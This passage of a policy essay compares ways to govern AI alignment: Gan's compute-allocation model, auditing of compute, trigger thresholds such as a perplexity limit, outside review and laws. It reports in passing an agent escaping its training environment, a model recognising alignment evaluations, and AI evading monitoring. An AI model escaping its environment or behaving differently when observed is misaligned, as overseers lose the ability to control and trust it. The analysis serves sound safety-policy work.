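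The share reserved under minimax regret still depends on the probability. It is 10% if the highest plausible risk is 10% instead of 20%, and zero if the highest is 2%. People have to agree on the largest risk worth taking seriously and on roughly what the research can achieve. The rule also doesn't account for which end of the range is more likely, so a funder with good evidence that the risk is close to 0.1% should follow that evidence and reserve little. Minimax regret is most useful when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

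### How Gan's model works

The example doesn't show how long anything takes, or who gets less when safety gets more. Gan's model shows both. A developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI beats top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed.

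The developer's computing power doubles every six months, and the speed of progress rises with the square root of the computing power used for capability research. Halving capability research's share of computing power therefore slows progress by about 30% at first, but delays the finish by only about four months because the developer keeps adding chips.

The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that this happens if it has not happened yet, is

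(a + b × speed) × e^(-S)

Here a is the monthly risk from running models at the current capability, b is the risk from each step to a more capable model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 - e^(-H). In the baseline, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the rise in capability.

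Each month of safety research adds to S an amount equal to

0.086 × (1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/5))

where s is safety's share of computing power in per cent. Half of the learning at the baseline share would happen without any dedicated computing power, for example because developers study models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Tripling safety's share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by 37%, and after 18 months the hazard is about 12% of what it would be with no safety knowledge, instead of 21%.

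Each extra chip also benefits customers less than the one before, and a regulator limits their loss, in the main case to 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. That allows their share to fall from 45% to 35.2%, which raises safety's share to 14.8%. Capability research keeps its 50%, so no model is delayed.

| What customers give up chips for | Risk if it was 75% at full speed | If it was 25% | If it was 5% |
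|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra: safety stays at 5% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| A constant safety share of 14.8% | 58% | 16% | 3.1% |
| A safety share of 25.8%, later cut to 5% | 52% | 14% | 2.7% |
| A safety share that starts above a third and falls in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% | 2.6% |

Customers lose the same amount of service in the last three rows. Reserving computing power early reduces risk more because the knowledge gained lowers all the later hazard. Each percentage point reserved early also takes less service from customers, because chips are scarcer and models weaker at the start. A given schedule cuts H by the same proportion whatever the starting risk, so the best one roughly halves a risk of 5%.

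All these numbers depend on assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's proposals, not from data. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is also a judgement from that example. The model is therefore built on the assumption that safety research works well. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk of catastrophe in the model is 97.9% at full speed and 96.8% with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

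### Who should give up the chips

Moving a percentage point of computing power to safety from capability research reduces the hazard by about 25% more than moving it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous level. But it also delays the point when capability research finishes and frees its chips for other uses. If customers could use almost all of those chips immediately, they would lose a lot from the delay, and in the baseline safety's share should come from them. If they could use none, some of it should also come from capability research. The recommendation changes when customers' share of computing power after capability research finishes would be about 63.5%.

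Where the chips for alignment should come from also depends on how a company divides its chips today. Gan finds that when capability research uses more than 64% of the total, they should come from that research whatever happens afterwards, since losing a percentage point delays a large programme only slightly. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing went on something other than serving paying customers. This suggests taking the chips from capability research, although some of the 73% served free users.

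Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about timing. The project objects to constant shares because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. When Gan's model slows capability research, it does so mostly at the start, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each later level of capability. The main run of the model assumes that safety research gets no more productive as AI improves. Shifting safety computing power later, relative to what customers get, could make sense only if that productivity rose more than threefold over the period. A rise that large seems plausible if AI systems become good at alignment research.

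### What a fixed share gives up

To find out how much is lost by committing early, Gan tested constant shares against 13 versions of how safety research might work. Safety research was weaker in some versions, its findings transferred badly to more capable models in others, and in three it also advanced capability. For each limit on what customers could lose, Gan used minimax regret to choose one share for all 13 versions.

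In the ten versions where safety work didn't advance capability, the chosen share came within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant share. Committing early therefore added very little risk. But this compares the chosen share only with other constant shares. In the main case, the best constant share leaves a 58% risk and the best schedule leaves 51%, so never changing the share adds about seven percentage points of risk.

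When safety work also sped up capability, the chosen share did up to 5.9 points worse than the best share in the main case. The extra speed raised the risk only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%. Most of the loss came from reserving too little for safety. Better models reached customers sooner, which made up for some of the service they had given up, so a regulator who had known this could have reserved more.

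### Relabelling and checking

The obvious way for a company to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project staff think no regulator could reliably tell the two apart, because most research is a mixture of both and the company knows far more about it than the regulator does. They would instead require companies to publish the research, so a company that used its reserved chips for capability research would pay the full cost and share the results with every competitor.

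A company that must publish its code may keep its real production methods out of safety experiments, which makes the experiments less useful. To avoid this, the project would let auditors approve exceptions to the publication requirement. It would also start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

Dean and Larsen propose a different check. Companies would count any research that noticeably affects capability as capability research, and would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 other projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they used. Such a sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time if a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing power were mislabelled, and 45% of the time if 2% were. Someone would still have to recognise from its description that a project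 was mislabelled.

Measuring how much computing power a company uses is easier than judging what the company uses it for. A 2025 brief from a UN scientific advisory board lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things governments can verify now or soon. *Governing Through the Cloud* explains that companies that rent out chips can distinguish large training runs from the use of finished models without seeing confidential data. That would be enough to check whether a company reserves a minimum share for serving customers, but it might not be enough to check a minimum share for alignment, because safety experiments and capability experiments can look identical from outside.

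Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports and that there are no other chips. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. If they mean 6% of all computing power, an auditor could confirm most of a 25% minimum but could not tell whether a company had met a 5% one, so the cautious starting level would be the hardest to enforce.

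Companies are not ready for either kind of audit. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it plans its computing power as a single pool rather than by workload. Its 6% estimate relied on labels assigned on a best-effort basis.

### Weak projects

A quota can also lead people to fund bad research just to meet it. The risk is serious in alignment, where supervisors and grant assessors are already scarce. Raising alignment's share of research computing from 6% to a third would give existing teams more than five times as many chips without adding any researchers qualified to use them.

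This conflicts with Gan's advice to spend early. In the model, safety research can absorb five times as much computing power on the first day, with diminishing returns but no delay for hiring or training. Real teams would probably waste some of it. A better rule might raise the share over two or three years and let unspent money or computing power carry over, so that teams don't have to use it up by the end of the year. Companies could also use reserved chips to monitor their own models, which takes a lot of computing power but few extra researchers. A rule that counted monitoring toward the share would have to state this explicitly, or monitoring could use up the whole share.

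Funders can find more researchers outside the existing field. Britain's Alignment Project made its first 60 grants to researchers around the world, and UK AISI, the government institute that runs it, put the total funding at £27 million. OpenAI, which contributed about £5.6 million, lists complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science among the subjects. The grants show that people in other fields will work on alignment if they are paid to. It will take longer to find out whether the projects are any good. The whole fund is also tiny compared with a third of one large developer's research budget.

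### Rivals who reserve nothing

A company that reserves a share for alignment when its competitors don't may fall behind them. OpenAI's alignment team lost its chips to other uses within the company, and some departing staff accused the company of putting products before safety. A legal minimum for every developer in a country would remove this pressure from domestic competitors, but not from foreign ones.

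How far reserving computing power for safety would set a country back depends on where that computing power comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from customers does not delay capabilities. Taking most of it from capability research, by cutting that research's share from 50% to about 41%, delays the finish by 1.2 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power. On either view, the United States could probably reserve around 15% without losing its lead, even if China reserves nothing. However, Gan's model assumes that a company can keep buying chips at the same rate after selling less to customers, so it omits any delay caused by lost revenue.

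By contrast, the AI Futures Project's full plan leaves only 5% of computing power for capability research. By Gan's formula, that would delay the finish by about 15 months, or about 10 if, as the project assumes, the safety work advances capability as much as another 5% of computing power would. Either delay would use up most or all of the year. The United States could keep to the full plan for about that long on its own, but continuing any longer would require China to slow down too.

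## Trigger thresholds, outside review and standing bodies for alignment

Reserving a share of resources for alignment determines how much the research gets, but not what a developer should do if it falls behind the models. That requires deciding in advance when work should stop, who will check the developer's claims, and who will monitor the risks as new models replace old ones. Such arrangements can be compared by what probability estimate they need, who pays for them, who can halt work, and how something similar fared in an earlier case.

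### What developers have promised

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules for managing risks from their most capable models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), these frameworks specify dangerous capabilities in advance and explain how test results will affect decisions to develop or release a model. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

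A trigger threshold is a level of AI capability that, once a model reaches it, obliges developers to act. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) noted that 16 companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It argued that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can accept such rules, because the costly action follows only if a model reaches the threshold. Suppose crossing a threshold would oblige developers to halt work at a cost of $20 billion. Someone who sees a 2% chance of crossing it by 2030 expects the rule to cost $400 million, while someone who sees a 50% chance expects it to cost $10 billion but also sees a greater need for the rule. They can both sign without agreeing on the overall chance of catastrophe, but they still have to agree on how dangerous a model with that capability would be without extra safeguards.

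Anthropic introduced the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in version 3, in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, ten weeks after version 3.2. Frequent revision lets a company replace a bad test quickly, but it also lets the company rewrite the rules that bind it.

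OpenAI's framework has two levels, "high" capability, which requires safeguards before release, and "critical" capability, which also requires them during development. OpenAI held up training in the summer of 2026 partly because of concern about the critical level in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's latest delays came from its managers' judgement. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step and not a response to a particular security incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,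 2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If each generation took 90 days and the wait added a full 14 days, progress would slow by about 13%. Amodei said the wait could grow over time.

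Frameworks are also becoming harder to apply. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some upper bound, which requires tests the model fails. A model that passes every available test might be slightly above the threshold or far above it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests using unsolved research problems instead. Models would still fail some of these, but failing to solve an open problem in geometry is weak evidence that a model couldn't help with a cyberattack.

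### A shared limit on intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control over their future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

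Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies get left behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its restricted training environment, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh for a first proposal, but it will be fair if OpenAI never adds the missing parts.

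For a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

loss = -(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pN)/N

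perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below a set perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. The limit would be a floor because better models have lower perplexity. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity has practical advantages as a limit because it is a single number that developers already track and can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although they helped competitors see where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, urged Anthropic to publish its scores too.

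### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

One drawback of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the capability index Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, explains that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

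OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4 would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the same limit would have more effect now.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could train a model in ways that worsen its score without weakening it. For example, the developer could make the model put a fifth of its probability on a meaningless symbol that never appears in the test. Every correct token would then get four-fifths of its former probability, and a perplexity of 8 would rise to 10, but anyone could recover the original model by ignoring the symbol.

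Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a cruder example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability. They think auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

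Honest differences between companies are harder to deal with. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but not differences in the companies' training data.

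Kaplan's remaining objection, which matters most for alignment, is that a limit on pretraining could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. It would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

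Larsen and his co-authors of the AI Futures Project support the proposal, though they accept that researchers would keep discovering better methods during a pause and that a company could use them all at once if the limit were lifted or broken. They think this would make a pause harmful only if the later surge did more damage than the extra time did good. They want a neutral third party to judge compliance, and would prefer a version that also limited progress in training methods. Their case depends on people using the extra time to do more work on alignment, because otherwise a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

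Kaplan proposes adding three measures to loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) makes a similar suggestion in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. More measures would catch more dangers but also cause more false alarms. If each of four measures had a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, and the errors were independent, about 19% of safe models would trip at least one.

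### Why capability is harder to pin down than an impact

The asteroid agencies could set a warning threshold of 1% because a probability means the same thing for every asteroid. AI capability has no comparable unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. In indexes that combine many tests, as in IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistician's assumptions.

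A threshold can work without a unit, because it only has to separate models that need more safeguards from those that don't, and a scale with uneven steps can do that. The more serious difficulty is knowing where on the scale the danger begins. An impact probability can be multiplied by the expected damage, but no formula converts a capability score of 149 into a probability of losing control. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

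Measured capability also depends on the tester. Better instructions or tools can raise a model's score without changing the model, so a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Astronomers can miss asteroids too, but a model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it is observed.

Trigger thresholds need a safety margin. Suppose danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a person 100 hours, and the length of task models can handle doubles every four months. A company that tests every four months has to act at 50 hours, because a model just under that level could reach about 100 by the next test. If testers also tend to underestimate models by half, the company has to act when a model tests at 25 hours. A company in a hurry would call that far too cautious, and it would be hard to prove the company wrong from the test results alone.

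### Who checks the developers

Outside review can correct a developer's errors only if reviewers see enough of the system, can safely criticise it, and have some way to make the developer respond. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes a promise of outside review. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks it, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

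The auditor's findings go to the company's board, so the company decides whether to act on them. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it "a start". Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who might sit on it, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

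Public institutes offer a check that the developer doesn't pay for. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is government-funded and has technical staff who test models before release. It does this under voluntary agreements and can't demand access or block a release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A good result under those conditions is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

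Independent nonprofits sometimes get deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week review of OpenAI's internal monitoring by one researcher from METR, an American evaluation group, and one from Redwood Research. They found gaps, including training runs that nobody was monitoring when the review began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. The reviewers had expertise, access and permission to publish, but they could not order changes, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to invite them again.

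A single independent body with legal powers would remove that dependence. Biology gives reason to worry about the alternative, because research institutions and funding agencies sent very few experiments for special review. One body could hold every AI developer to the same standard and notice faults that several of them share. But it could be slow. The federal biology reviewers normally have 90 days for a case, while some AI developers replace their models every few months.

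A second reviewer helps most by using different methods. Suppose a developer's tests and an outside reviewer's tests each miss 30% of dangerous models. If the errors are independent, 9% of dangerous models get past both, but nearly 30% do if the reviewer repeats the developer's tests. It may be best for one public body to hold the power to stop a release while several groups do the testing, although those groups would compete for the same few experienced people.

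### Panels, funds and declarations

International bodies last longer than company policies, but most of them summarise research instead of directing it. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and on safeguards, but makes no policy recommendations. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must report every year, and its work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

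Both bodies can influence research by naming questions that nobody has answered well enough for the next report, though neither can fund a study or halt a training run. The IPCC did this with damage from high warming, and few researchers responded until governments and funders took an interest. A panel on AI would have more effect if a funder had already agreed to pay for work on the gaps the panel identified.

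The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project works more like such a funder. It published a list of open problems and awarded grants to people who proposed to work on them, so it directs effort as well as describing it. Justifying the grants requires only a rough judgement that the risk is serious and that research might help, and the project has no authority over developers. NASA's separate budget for asteroid defence is a good precedent for giving alignment its own public fund.

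Declarations have done less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that month, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could be useful, since biosafety specialists lacked records of minor accidents when they tried to estimate the chance of an escape.

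Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). This is only a request so far, and some developers say they want something stronger. OpenAI has asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. A body with that power would need the agreement of the United States and China, whose companies do most frontier development.

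### Duties already in law

Two laws already require developers to work on severe risks. One is the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has obliged companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice written to help companies comply lists loss of control among the risks they should assess, which brings alignment within the law. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, but it can't stop the company training the model in another country.

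California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it covers models that evade their developer's control. It makes previously voluntary frameworks enforceable but lets each company choose most of what its framework requires. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. At the rate You estimates, Anthropic spends that much on computing in about 13 minutes. Bad publicity from a violation would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

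Neither law specifies how much alignment research a company must do. Developers pay for compliance, and they can often comply by testing for a problem that nobody knows how to fix. The asteroid law of 2005 had the opposite weakness because it set a clear goal without providing the money to meet it.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Probability estimate it needs | Who pays | Who can halt work | Earlier case |
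|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | Danger from a model that has the stated capability | The developer | The developer | Biology before 2024: four reviews in seven years |
| A shared limit on capability | Danger beyond the agreed level | Developers | Nobody named so far | Asteroid thresholds: agencies met promptly, then chose to wait |
| Outside testing by invitation | None, since it supplies evidence | The developer, donors or taxpayers | The developer | Planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas: reviewers exposed an implausible risk estimate |
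| A single review body with legal powers | The highest risk the public will accept | Taxpayers or developers' fees | The body | The 2026 biology reviewers: they only advise, and it is too soon to judge |
| An international scientific panel | None, since it reports other people's | Governments | Nobody | The IPCC: strong on evidence, slow to prompt research on extremes |
| A public research fund | A rough sense that the risk is serious and research could help | Taxpayers and donors | Nobody | NASA's separate asteroid budget: the telescope got built |
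| The EU's AI Act | Which risks count as systemic | Developers | The Commission, for the European market | The 2005 asteroid law: a duty without money missed its date |
| California's law | Which harms count as catastrophic | Developers | Nobody, though courts can fine | The 2026 biology declarations: heavier penalties, no results yet |

The case for scientific panels and research funds depends least on reliable risk estimates, but neither can halt work. The power to do that is harder to justify without some agreement about the danger, which may explain why most governments have left it with the developers.

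### Rules that outlive the danger

One objection to these measures is that institutions are hard to close. If alignment turns out to be easy, a review body could go on delaying useful products for decades, because its staff would have an incentive to find new dangers. The direct cost would be modest. A body that spent $100 million a year for 20 years too long would waste $2 billion, which is worth risking if the body lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by even 0.2 percentage points. The delays could cost far more than the staff, so the objection is strongest against bodies that can halt work and weak against panels and funds.

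Rules can also loosen, as the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA did, partly because experiments continued under them and produced evidence about safety. A complete halt to AI development would produce much less evidence of that kind.

A more immediate worry is that rules will entrench the wrong theory of the danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws then taking shape assumed AI would advance mainly through larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models are subject to their strictest duties, and the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. A perplexity limit would build the same assumption about pretraining into a new rule.

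Leaving the details to developers avoids this, but then they can change the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. A law could instead fix the duty to prevent a harm and let an outside body choose the measurements, with a public review every two years. The EU already lets the Commission update its computing threshold.

The law would also have to specify what happens if a review runs late. The American replacement policy on dangerous pathogen research, for example, was more than ten months late. Developers would gain from delay if an AI limit expired on its review date, and people who wanted to stop AI altogether would gain from delay if the limit stayed in force indefinitely. Keeping the old limit for a fixed extra period, perhaps six months, would give both sides a reason to finish the review.
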